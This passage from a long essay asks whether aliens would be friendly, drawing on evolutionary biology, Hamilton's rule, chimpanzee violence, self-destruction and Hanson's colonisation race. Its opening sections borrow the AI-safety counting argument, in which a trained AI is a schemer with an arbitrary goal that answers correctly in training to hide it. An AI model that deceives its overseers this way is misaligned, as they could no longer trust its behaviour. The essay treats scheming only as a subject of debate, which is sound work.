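Several AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Belrose and Pope's parody counts the ways of matching inputs with outputs, but training searches through settings of the network, and a simple rule corresponds to far more settings than a complicated one.

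Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A program that memorises its training examples might need 600 of them, leaving 400 bits free to give any answers to new questions, so there are 2^400 such programs. A program that has found the general rule might need only 100 bits. The other 900 can hold anything without affecting what the program does, so there are 2^900 such programs. Counted this way, programs that have learned the rule vastly outnumber those that memorised the examples, and the count no longer leads to the false prediction.

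One commenter under the essay argued that counting and simplicity are closely related, because a shorter description leaves more bits free. The commenter used this to defend the worry about AI, since "pick a goal at random" is itself a short instruction. If something in training works like that, it could produce a capable machine with an arbitrary goal. Good performance in training would not rule this out, because a clever enough schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal.

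This is a strong reply to the parody, but it depends on some ways of counting being better than others. Counting programs gives a better prediction than counting ways of matching inputs with outputs because it is closer to what happens in training. Another reader made the point with a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Once we know that some possibilities are much more probable than others, the number of improbable ones matters little.

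Carlsmith defended a more modest version of the argument. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably had Chinese food. Learning that he played golf on another day, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, should hardly change our guess about his dinner. Carlsmith agreed that this reasoning was not rigorous and that evidence about Bob's tastes would quickly outweigh it.

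The example is persuasive partly because restaurants need customers. A town can keep a thousand Chinese restaurants open only if a lot of people eat in them, so the number of restaurants is evidence about what people there choose. The number of possible value systems has no similar connection to how often evolution produces them, because a value system is possible even if no species ever adopts it.

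A bolder reply appeared in the comments on both the essay and the 2026 post. It grants that we have to choose a measure, but says that friendly values will be rare on almost any measure unless we deliberately build in a lot of specific information to favour them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments", because it treats the possible measures as if we were picking one at random, when we should be trying to find out which is right. The point about specific information is harder to dismiss. If friendly aliens are common, something must make them common, but that could be an ordinary fact about how intelligent species come to exist rather than a deliberate addition to the measure.

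### What carries over from machines to aliens

The objection to an undefended measure and the lesson of the parody both apply to aliens as well as AI. The parody's lesson is about a form of argument, so it holds whatever possibilities are being counted.

Belrose and Pope also give positive reasons for optimism about AI, but these concern how developers train networks, so they don't apply to aliens. Their 0.1% figure for scheming therefore gives us no reason to think that unfriendly aliens are rare.

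In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges argues against pessimism about AI on the grounds that developers start from existing systems and human data, and so explore only a small region of the space of possible minds. Gyges accepts that training with no human values in the data or the objective would produce few or no human-like values, but considers this a weak claim because AI developers depend so heavily on human data. Alien species, by contrast, would normally develop without human data. Whether something else, such as the need to cooperate, would shape their values in a similar way is a question about evolution.

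The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests a restriction on the principle of indifference that is more useful for aliens than for AI. He would spread probability evenly over only the most basic factors in an explanation, and work out the rest from those. If the workers in the cube factory set the side length on a dial, we should spread our probability evenly over lengths and calculate the volumes. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they argue that even on his view nobody should apply the principle to an AI's goals. They think that talk of goals summarises patterns in behaviour, so behaviour is more basic than goals.

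An alien's values result from its species' long history, including what it eats, what preys on it, how it raises its young and how many others it lives among, so they are not basic on anyone's account. Under Huemer's rule, we would have to assign equal probabilities to the possible conditions, or to whatever caused them, and then work out the probabilities of different values from there. This can change the answer greatly. In the earlier example with twenty features, starting from whether a species lives in groups raised the chance of a complete match from one in a million to about 6%.

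Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle about evolution from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that wants flies and a frog that wants small black dots catch equally many flies, so selection favours neither. Belrose and Pope say that this doesn't matter, because both frogs behave well in any situation they are likely to face. That is right for frogs in a pond, but an alien species with spacecraft may face situations unlike those it evolved in. Two species might have treated their neighbours equally well for a million years, one out of sympathy and the other because the neighbours could retaliate, but they might treat a weaker species from another star quite differently.

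### Giving more weight to simple values

A defender of the counting argument could give up equal weights and say that simpler value systems are more probable. There are good reasons to prefer simplicity in science. Schwarz imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. We would expect the other 900 to be black too. But if each of those could be black or white, and we gave every combination the same probability, the chance that all were black would be one in 2^900, a number with 271 digits. Equal probabilities would make it impossible to learn from experience. We do learn, perhaps because we rightly treat "all ravens are black" as more probable than some complicated mixture.

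Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, made this precise. In his approach, a computer reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses. The chance that the first n tosses produce a particular n-bit program is 2^-n, so a program that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, these probabilities never add up to more than one. Even an endless list of descriptions can therefore be given probabilities, which shrink rapidly as the descriptions get longer.

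The measure depends on the programming language. As Schwarz notes, any theory can be written as a single letter in a language invented for the purpose. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes a program's length by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but a translator of 1,000 bits could still change the weight of a value system by a factor of 2^1,000. Schwarz thinks there must be one privileged language for measuring simplicity, though he doesn't know how to define it. He also admits that his approach gives no clear answer about the cube factory.

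If we settle on a language anyway, the result at first looks even worse for friendly aliens than equal weights did. For example, if human values take 8,000 bits to write down and "make paperclips" takes 100, the paperclip goal gets 2^7,900 times as much weight.

But a short program can have complicated results, and the laws of chemistry together with natural selection might be such a program. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 500 bits to describe a process in which life evolves on many planets. Picking out a species like ours takes about 37 more bits on Arbital's imaginary odds, for a total of 537. Human-like values then have a weight of about 2^-537, which is tiny but far more than 2^-8,000.

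Every evolved species depends on the same 500 bits, so those bits cancel out when we compare evolved species with one another. The remaining 37 bits are another way of writing one in a hundred billion. If one evolved species in ten had values like ours, it would take only about 3.3 bits to pick one out, however complicated the values were. The calculation therefore no longer depends on the preference for simplicity, only on how often evolution produces values like ours.

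A simple process might give every species arbitrary goals, as in the commenter's short instruction, "pick a goal at random". Another might push many species towards the same few goals. Both processes are short to describe, and we could learn which is closer to the truth only from biology.

### How rare things become common

Gyges points out that creationists use counting arguments against evolution. They calculate that only a minute share of possible proteins would work, by some estimates as few as one in 10^77, and conclude that no protein could have arisen without a designer. The calculation assumes that the whole protein has to appear at once. But natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them over many generations, and a protein that works tends to resemble others that work. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so evolution can get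 from one to the other fairly easily.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives an example closer to the question about aliens. Only a tiny share of the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common on Earth, because selection repeatedly favoured legs.

These examples show that selection can make a very rare possibility common, but not that it does so for friendliness. Legs and colour vision help the animals that have them, so selection could favour them from the start. An alien species gets no advantage from caring about humans before it has met any. If it does care about us, that will be because selection, or something later in its history, gave it a more general concern that happens to include us.

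Counting is a fair guide to the parts of an alien's values that no process favours or disfavours. Suppose a species could come to enjoy any of a thousand kinds of pattern in sound, all equally easy to develop and none affecting survival. The chance that it would enjoy the kind we do would be one in a thousand. If sympathy for strangers were like that, few species would feel it, and the pessimists would be right.

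## How far does evolution narrow the values aliens could have?

Whether sympathy for strangers is a matter of luck depends on what natural selection does to social animals. Selection requires only that living things vary, that their offspring resemble them, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. It doesn't require DNA, carbon or a planet like Earth.

A molecule that always copied itself perfectly would never vary, so selection couldn't act on it, but it would never become anything more than a molecule. Eyes, limbs and brains have many parts that work together, and biologists know of nothing except selection that builds such things without a designer. Aliens might have designers, but the first designers must have evolved.

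The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum based his book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) on the idea that natural selection also shapes life on other planets. In a Nautilus interview, *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), he said that scientists know of no "Mechanism B" that could replace natural selection. He admitted that it is uncomfortable to believe in something because nobody can think of an alternative. But he added that selection starts so easily that most planets with life would have it even if Mechanism B existed.

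### Convergent evolution

The main evidence that natural selection limits what aliens could be like is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar features because they face similar problems. Flight evolved at least four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, each time with wings. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET, so where is he* notes that the octopus's camera eye, which is much like ours, evolved independently.

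The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, takes this idea further than most, calling the evolution of something like a human inevitable. He also thinks we are alone in the galaxy, and calls the combination a paradox. *Life's Solution* (2024), a summary of a lecture by Conway Morris, gives examples at very different scales. The enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which helps carbon dioxide react with water, evolved at least five times. Sperm whales and elephants independently developed similar societies.

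Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, thought that if we could "replay the tape" of life, it would come out differently. Kershenbaum replies in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021) that much would differ but many things would be the same. We have four limbs because a fish with four fins crawled out of the sea, and we could easily have had six. Wings evolve repeatedly because physics allows few other ways to fly. He thinks the mathematics of evolution also constrains social life.

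Values are ends, unlike wings and eyes, but evolution can still make them converge because animals tend to want for their own sake the things that helped their ancestors reproduce. If avoiding injury helped on every planet, most aliens probably dislike injury, which is why Bostrom expected evolved aliens to have some familiar motives. Convergence is a poorer guide to values when different wants would have led to the same behaviour. For example, a frog that wants flies and a frog that wants small black dots would both catch flies.

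Someone can believe strongly in convergence and still be pessimistic about contact. In *Predicting extraterrestrials*, Conway Morris (2011) wrote that science fiction is almost certainly wrong to make aliens repulsively unfamiliar, but may well be right to make them dangerous. According to a press report quoted by Big Think, he thought they might share our greed, our violence and our habit of exploiting other people's resources. Hawking had the same worry, and Conway Morris supports it with an argument from biology.

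### What it takes to build a radio telescope

This debate concerns only aliens that have technology. Kershenbaum told Nautilus that planets might be full of creatures as clever as dolphins, and we would never hear from them, because dolphins have no hands and no use for technology. If technology requires certain values, those values could be common among the aliens we might meet even if they were rare among intelligent aliens as a whole.

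Cooperation is the obvious candidate for a value that technological aliens would share. Building a radio telescope takes many individuals, and Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that they must be able to exchange a very large number of ideas. A system flexible enough for that would count as a language. He also expects such a species to have something like art and stories. Our ancestors sang, danced and told stories long before they did science, and he thinks they did so because it bound groups together and passed on useful ideas.

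He has a similar account of intelligence. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that our kind of intelligence probably came almost entirely from the demands of social life. Our ancestors had to remember who had worked with them and who had annoyed them, and decide whom to side with. Many animals can learn clever tricks, but he thinks this social intelligence is much rarer.

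*The Science of Aliens, Part I*, an astrobiologist's column in Air & Space Magazine, argues that intelligent aliens probably had predatory ancestors, because hunters such as wolves have to predict what their prey will do and coordinate with their pack. The aliens would also have had to pass knowledge between generations, which is difficult for a very aggressive species. The column contrasts chimpanzees and gorillas with *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an ancestor of ours from more than four million years ago. Its females supposedly chose their own mates, which made the males less aggressive and the group more tolerant of outsiders and new tools. However, bones are weak evidence of how *Ardipithecus* treated strangers.

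The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Kershenbaum's book in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, could "somewhat buy" the claim that something like sex, predation, social life and language must come before human-level technology. But he rejected the claim that the aliens we meet would still resemble us, because they would have changed so much since reaching our stage. Kershenbaum replied that they were not far apart and that, as a zoologist, he had given only one chapter to what happens after biology. They agree about the earlier stages, so a species that reaches our level of technology has probably had a long history of cooperation, though it may have cooperated with only some of those it met.

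### Kin selection

A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense seems bound to die out, because the helper leaves fewer offspring. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such a gene can spread. If the helper's relatives carry the same gene, the gene may gain more copies through them than it loses through the helper. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

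rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the animal it helps, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, r, measures how much more likely they are to share a gene than two random members of the population. In a species that reproduces as ours does, r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that another animal can raise three more. If the other is a full sibling, rb (relatedness times benefit) is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so selection favours helping. If the other is a cousin, rb is only 3/8, so selection works against helping unless the cousin gains more than eight offspring. If the two are unrelated, r is zero and no benefit is large enough.

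Kershenbaum expects evolution to favour helping relatives on other worlds too. Meerkats help to raise one another's young, and he told Jacqueline Garget, in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, a Cambridge University feature about his book, that people help their families for the same underlying reason. He explained to Carroll that this doesn't depend on sexual reproduction, since a bacterium that reproduces by dividing is still more closely related to its immediate descendants than to distant ones. But he also warned Quanta Magazine that nobody knows what serves as genes in aliens. Relatedness might work quite differently among them, which might make their social lives different too. Relatedness between aliens and humans would still be zero.

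Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, but animals act on feelings that roughly follow kinship rather than calculating the rule. Cues such as finding a chick in one's own nest set off these feelings, and they can mislead. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Kindness that evolved to help relatives can therefore extend to another species, though nobody could rely on humans setting off the right cue in an alien.

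### Reciprocity

Unrelated animals also help each other when they can expect something in return. Suppose a favour costs the giver c, and there is a probability w that the other animal later returns a favour worth b. Helping then pays on average when

wb > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w, the chance that the favour is returned, in place of relatedness. If the returned favour is worth three times what the helper gave up, helping benefits the helper on average as long as w is more than one in three. An animal that you will never meet again can't return the favour, so w is zero.

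Reciprocity and other kinds of mutual benefit can evolve between species. Some aphids carry bacteria that supply them with amino acids missing from their diet, and the aphids feed the bacteria sugars. Neither can reproduce without the other. Selection produced this cooperation without giving the aphids any concern for bacteria in general, or probably any concern at all.

Kin selection gives aliens no reason to care about humans. Reciprocity would lead them to treat us decently if they expected to deal with us again and we could help them or retaliate. Neither would protect us if we were weak and useless to them. A pessimist can therefore accept everything Kershenbaum says about cooperation and still expect most aliens to be unfriendly to humans.

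Many humans care about strangers who can never repay them, and even about animals of other species, which is a difficulty for the pessimist. Kin selection and reciprocity shaped our ancestors too, but neither explains concern this broad, so something else must have extended it.

### Soares's three conditions

Soares, who wrote the nest-builders' parable with Yudkowsky, thinks that wide human concern came from a combination of three conditions:

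1. Our ancestors' success depended on more people than their close relatives.
2. They were not clever enough to work out how much each favour would bring back.
3. Selection has had too little time to trim their concern back to the cases where it paid.

The second condition explains why our ancestors helped others out of feeling instead of calculating what they would get back. An animal that could predict the benefit of every favour would do best by helping only when it gained, but one that couldn't might do better with a general fondness for those around it, even if it sometimes helped someone who would never return the favour. That fondness is then a value of its own, and it can extend to others the animal wouldn't have helped if it had calculated the benefit.

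Of the three conditions, the first seems likely to hold on other planets for any species that builds radio telescopes, unless it lives in hives. The second is also plausible, because brains use a lot of energy and social life is complicated. A species might evolve to be much better than us at social calculation before it invented anything, but only if the benefit outweighed the extra food its brain would need.

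The third is harder to judge, but population genetics has a standard approximation for how long a gene takes to spread. A gene that gives its carriers an advantage of s in a population of N takes about (2/s) × ln(2N) generations to reach everyone. With a population of 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, that is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years for humans. With an advantage of 0.1%, it is about half a million years. Real social feelings depend on many genes, so this is only a rough guide.

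Humans have probably lived in gossiping groups for longer than 50,000 years. If a gene that reduced our concern for outsiders had arisen early in that time and given a steady 1% advantage, it should have spread to everyone by now. Perhaps the advantage was smaller, or no such gene arose. Or perhaps the benefits of concern for outsiders made up for its disadvantages, because people prefer partners who really care about others to partners who are merely calculating. In that case, such concern could last without the third condition, and more alien species might have it.

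Soares is very unsure, but he tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly.

### Other ways to do the work of kindness

*Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) responds to an argument similar to the idea that caring about others benefits those who care. People who expect kindness to emerge in AI had pointed out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. They argued that humans are good at spotting people who want to make deals without caring about anyone, and that such people do worse as a result. On this argument, any young mind that grows up among others might learn to care about them.

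Soares replied that kindness probably helped our ancestors form alliances and trust one another, and that other traits could have done the same. A creature could build a long record of honesty. It could have a mind that others can easily read, so that they know when it means what it promises. Or it could merge completely with its allies, much as the Super Happies share their thoughts. Aliens with a perfect record of honesty would be safe to make a treaty with, but they would have no reason to help anyone they had no treaty with.

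He also argued that human kindness has many details that could be different in another species. Two kind species might differ in how far they adopt others' goals, how long they stay patient, what they count as cheating, and where tolerance ends and friendship begins. Power corrupts humans, but something else might corrupt another kind of mind, and its neighbours wouldn't know to guard against it.

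Soares also argues that people probably understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI with a very different design might lack this kind of empathy. The argument is weaker for aliens. Soares calls the arrangement a plausible shortcut for evolution because humans are built alike, and members of an alien species usually would be too. But the shortcut would work best on their own kind. An alien that relied on it might feel nothing when it saw a human in pain, because it wouldn't recognise the pain.

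Lastly, Soares thinks a mind that looks for conflicts among its own goals might decide that its kindness was a mistake and remove it. If it cared only about people it could see, for example, it could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or about no one.

Soares's LessWrong post *Niceness is unnatural* is about AI, and he expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than an AI would. One commenter preferred the word "contingent" to "unnatural", because niceness occurs "often and reliably in nature". This is true of niceness to offspring, mates and allies, which is evidence against the view that every kind of kindness is a freak accident, but it is weaker evidence of kindness to strangers. A second commenter thought very different minds were more likely to share the ideas of niceness and cooperation than human values as a whole, but agreed that these ideas might be specific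 to a world made up mainly of human minds. A third wanted experiments, because Soares says only that kindness "presumably" worked through alliances.

### Hives

Ants and termites cooperate more thoroughly than humans, and most of them never reproduce. A termite worker shares, on average, half her genes with her brothers and sisters, the same share she would have with her own offspring. If she can help her mother raise more young than she could raise alone, she passes on more of her genes by helping. This depends on the queen having a single mate. If the queen had several, many of the workers would be only half-siblings, and their interests would begin to diverge.

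The cells of a body cooperate for a similar reason. A skin cell never passes on its genes directly, but it carries the same genes as the cells that become sperm or eggs. Biologists think complex life on Earth arose through several steps in which separate living things stopped reproducing alone and became parts of a larger one. Complex aliens probably evolved through similar steps, and on some planets evolution might have gone further and produced societies made of societies.

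We can't infer how an organism or group will treat outsiders from how well its members or parts cooperate. The cells of a human body work together almost perfectly, yet humans eat other organisms. Ants cooperate within their colonies, which fight wars with their neighbours.

Kershenbaum doubts that a hive would develop our sort of intelligence. He told Carroll that if people became clever by deciding whom to trust and whom to fight, a society of clones would have had little reason to become clever. He could imagine, though, bees in a harsh environment developing a kind of language, because they would need to exchange more information to survive. The columnist in Air & Space Magazine notes that social insects farm, build complex housing and keep it clean, but thinks their genes fix too much of their behaviour for them to adapt easily when conditions change.

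If a hive species did reach other stars, it would probably fail Soares's first condition, because its members would have dealt almost only with relatives. It might be unusually peaceful at home, but that would be poor evidence of how it would treat us.

### Killing among mammals

Biologists can check part of this on Earth by looking at how animals treat outsiders of their own species. If social life made animals gentle in general, social species should kill each other less than solitary species do.

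José María Gómez and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected data on more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. They found that animals killed members of their own species in almost 40% of the species studied, and that these killings accounted for about 0.3% of deaths on average. They predicted a figure of about 2% for humans from our place in the mammal family tree, which was similar to the evidence from prehistoric bands and tribes. Killing was more common in social and territorial species than in solitary ones without territories. Some of the species with no recorded killings may have been observed too rarely, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that living in groups makes animals peaceful.

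Our closest relatives are more informative, because they are both clever and social. Michael Wilson and colleagues gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities for *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014). They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, 58 of them observed and the rest inferred or suspected. About two thirds were attacks on members of another community, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Communities that people had disturbed more did not kill more, so the researchers think chimpanzees kill because it brings them benefits such as food and mates.

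An attack in which the attackers outnumber the victim eight to one takes a good deal of cooperation. The ability to form alliances, which supposedly leads a species towards technology, also lets it kill its neighbours safely. *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* quotes Kershenbaum himself as writing that violence "may be necessary for large-scale cooperation and innovation".

Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing across four bonobo communities, compared with more than eight per community among chimpanzees. The comparison is rough, because there were few bonobo communities and researchers followed communities for different lengths of time. Still, the gap is very large for two species that separated only one or two million years ago. Both live in groups, remember one another and form alliances, so those abilities evidently allow very different treatment of outsiders.

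In *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard (2014) compared 260 species and found that males kill infants in 119 of them. Unlike the Babyeaters, who eat their own children, these males typically kill the young of other males, and the mothers can then conceive again sooner. The habit evolved mainly in social species in which a few males father most of the young. It tends to disappear where females mate with many males, because no male can then be sure that an infant isn't his.

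### What one planet can show

Mammals inherited many traits, including milk, from the same ancestors, so a thousand species of mammal don't amount to a thousand separate experiments. Infanticide is advantageous partly because a nursing mother often can't conceive, so a species that fed its young in some other way might never develop the habit. Statisticians can allow for shared ancestry when they compare mammals with one another, as Gómez and colleagues did, but they have no method for working out what would have happened without it.

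Traits that evolved several times independently are better evidence of what to expect elsewhere. Wings evolved four times and eyes at least forty, so we can be fairly confident that some aliens have them. Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that humans and octopuses also evolved intelligence independently, because their last common ancestor was "a little slime ball" that lived around 800 million years ago. Advanced technology has appeared only once, and that one case can't show how common concern for outsiders is among technological species, because humans could be here asking the question whether 90% of those species had it or 1%.

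Life on Earth can show that something is possible and how it works. Chimpanzees show that a clever, cooperative animal can be deadly to its neighbours, and bonobos show that it need not be. Hamilton's rule would hold on a planet with no mammals because it depends on inheritance. But the percentages of mammals that kill one another are very weak evidence of how common such killing is on other planets.

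### How much evolution helps

Evolution greatly raises the chance that aliens share some of our values. Nearly all technological species probably have most of the motives that Bostrom listed, such as avoiding injury and guarding a reputation. For motives like these, the probabilities of 0.7 or 0.9 in the earlier table of twenty features are more reasonable than 0.5.

Selection favours concern for outsiders much less, and only indirectly, as a side effect of feelings that served another purpose or as a way to be trusted by one's own group. If every technological species meets the first of Soares's conditions, and the other two are independent, the share with wide concern would be 25% if each of those two holds in half of such species, 1% if each holds in one in ten, and 81% if each holds in nine in ten. Nobody has measured how often either holds, and if caring is itself an advantage, the second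 of these conditions isn't needed.

Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than 2^-8,000, but evolution could still produce unfriendly aliens. An alien species could love its children, keep its promises and tell stories about its dead, and still attack strangers, as chimpanzees often do.

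## Which values survive self-destruction, expansion and the building of AI?

We can use evolution to infer roughly what a species is like when it builds its first radio telescope, but any aliens we meet will probably have left that stage long ago. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that humans have had radio for only about a century, which is almost nothing on an evolutionary timescale. Another civilisation has probably had radio for longer, and its values may have changed a great deal in that time.

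### Aldred's sequence

Will Aldred set out what might happen to alien values over that time in a comment under *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a 2023 forum post by Jim Buhler. Aldred starts by giving every possible value system the same probability. He assumes that every civilisation, even one made of machines, goes back to living things on some planet. Then he adjusts the probabilities in steps:

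1. Natural selection favours values that help their holders reproduce.
2. Cultural evolution favours some values over others, though he finds it harder to predict which.
3. Values that lead species to destroy themselves become rarer.
4. Values that lead species to spread through space become more common.
5. The move from biological to artificial minds undoes some of this selection.

Nobody can give equal probabilities to an endless list of value systems, but the choice of starting probabilities matters less if natural selection is strong. Each later step multiplies the ratio of friendly to unfriendly species. For example, if friendly species are twice as likely to survive some danger, the ratio doubles. That makes a big difference if the ratio was one to three, but hardly any if it was one to a million.

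To see how the steps combine, suppose 1,000 species have just become technological and 250 of them are friendly. That 25% comes from the earlier case in which two of Soares's conditions each hold half the time. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

### Cultural evolution

Culture can change much faster than genes, because a new idea can spread within a single generation, whereas even a useful gene can take thousands of generations to reach everyone.

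Some of the pressures on culture are probably the same everywhere. In any large society, people can benefit from a dam or an army without helping to pay for it, so societies that punish cheats will tend to build more of both. People who hire others need a way to tell who is honest, and people who trade need a way to enforce promises. These problems don't depend on human biology, and a species that never solved them would struggle to build a spacecraft.

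The solutions extend cooperation to millions of strangers, but only to those who can contribute, cheat or trade. A society could be fair to all of them and still give no weight to a species that can do none of these things. Soares is more hopeful about humans, noting that our concern for others has widened over recorded history. He thinks people developed something they already had in them. If he is right, culture might also widen the concern of an alien species that already cared somewhat about outsiders, but it might not create concern in a species that had none.

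A species' typical values may also matter less than those of the few members who steer it. On Earth, a long series of contests between regions, states and companies has concentrated much power in a few hands, and anywhere from ten to ten thousand people might decide how humanity uses its most powerful machines. The winners of such contests are probably more ambitious than average, so a kind species could have rather less kind leaders. This is speculation based on one planet, and it is unclear whether culture as a whole makes friendliness more or less common, so the figure of 250 friendly species stays unchanged for now.

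### Do aggressive species destroy themselves?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that old civilisations are peaceful because those devoted to territory and violence don't last long once they have weapons that can destroy everything. In their view, the survivors must have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect, and so must nearly every state and individual within them, since a single exception could be fatal. They concluded that the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are "those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*).

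Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* questions Sagan's motives for arguing that many intelligent species destroy themselves. The idea was a convenient explanation for why we have not heard from other civilisations if intelligent life is common, and it supported his campaign against nuclear weapons. These possible motives are a reason to check how much the argument can show, but they don't make it wrong.

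Suppose an aggressive species has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year and a peaceful one has a 0.01% chance. After 1,000 years, about 90% of the peaceful species and 37% of the aggressive ones survive. After 10,000 years, about 37% of the peaceful species survive but only one in 22,000 of the aggressive ones. The argument is therefore very strong if species spend many thousands of years on one planet with these weapons, and much weaker if they don't. Once a species has settled several stars, a single war can no longer easily kill everyone.

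If the dangerous period lasts 1,000 years, and we assume that all friendly species are peaceful and all unfriendly ones aggressive, 226 of the 250 friendly species and 276 of the 750 unfriendly ones survive, so the friendly share rises from 25% to 45%.

But a species can be peaceful at home and ruthless abroad. Apocalyptic weapons make it dangerous to attack an enemy who can strike back or who lives on the same planet, but an alien fleet attacking humans would face neither danger. Peace at home also doesn't have to come from tolerance. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the Babyeaters gave up war only after one side had killed everyone on the other. A world empire could also end war without tolerance, and so could mutual deterrence, which wouldn't protect a weaker species.

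Baum and colleagues describe a kind of selfishness that Sagan and Newman's argument does not cover. Human ethics often treats only human life and happiness as valuable in themselves, which makes it selfish at the level of a civilisation, however generous people are to one another. Members of an alien species might likewise treat each other with perfect respect while giving outsiders no moral weight.

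If half of the unfriendly species are like this, that half survives as often as the friendly species do. A total of 477 unfriendly species and 226 friendly ones then survive, so the friendly share is 32%. Self-destruction still raises the friendly share, but most of the increase is gone.

### Does sustainable growth make a species gentle?

A second argument for peaceful survivors concerns resources. It began as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no species has already filled the galaxy if technological life is common. A species could spread across the galaxy in roughly one million to a hundred million years, and the galaxy's disc is about ten billion years old. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) reply that this timescale assumes growth that no species can sustain. The people of Easter Island are thought to have used up their resources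 and suffered a collapse. Other societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have grown slowly or not at all.

Moving into space doesn't remove the limit. If a civilisation's frontier advances at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows with the cube of time, so it has eight times as many stars after twice as long. A population that grows by 1% a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in 1,000 years. If it keeps growing at that rate, it eventually outgrows the stars it can reach and has to slow down or collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the galaxy might contain slow-growing civilisations and ruins, but probably no species that is still growing exponentially.

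Slow growth does not by itself imply kindness, though the astronomer Michael Papagiannis linked the two in 1984, when he predicted a galaxy full of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" that had replaced material growth with other goals. Baum and colleagues say more cautiously that a species with well-managed resources would have less need of ours. They also say that sustainable human populations tend to protect their ecosystems, either because they need them or because they value them for their own sake.

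Only the second reason resembles friendliness. A species that looks after its forests because it wants timber in a thousand years is prudent, but it might treat an inhabited planet as another resource to manage well. Baum and colleagues accept that a civilisation could expand as fast as its resources could sustain and destroy us along the way.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a proposal for a civilisation that allows exponential growth at its frontier but enforces restraint deeper inside its territory, wherever resources run short. Anyone living beyond the frontier would meet the colonists who were still growing. The paper also objects that sustainability can't resolve the Fermi paradox if it stops only some species before they leave home, because the rest could still expand. We can therefore infer little about how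 a species treats outsiders from the fact that it limits its growth.

### The race at the frontier

If some species do expand, competition among their colonists may change what they want. Hanson argues in his essay *The Great Filter* that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered by the rest.

His 1998 paper works this out. Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony can do as it likes, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets to keep it. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that can each found a new colony. If it launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey, the average number of new colonies is

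G = N/A

Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives. Each colony then founds two more on average, so G is 2 and the number of colonies at the frontier doubles with each generation. A rival could send its seeds so far that only one in 1,000 survived. Its G would be 1, so it would still replace itself, and it would pull ahead. As long as G is above 1, a colony can get ahead by launching its seeds sooner or sending them further, so after enough generations G falls to 1 at the frontier.

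Hanson concludes that the colonists left at the frontier "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Colonists who fall behind but keep the same values hurry to catch up instead of building something that lasts.

Friendliness would be a disadvantage in such a race, because a colony that used resources to help others would have fewer left for seeds. The colonists' own comfort and art would be disadvantages for the same reason. Cruelty wouldn't help either, since it also takes time. The most successful colonists would be indifferent to everything except speed, and humans would consider them unfriendly.

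The effect needs many generations of colonists with different values. According to *Space races*, Hanson's colonists go through a great many generations because they make short trips, while a civilisation that sent its ships very long distances would need only a few and would face less of this pressure. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they can agree on rules and enforce them, reckless colonists need not win.

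### Expanding first and enjoying it later

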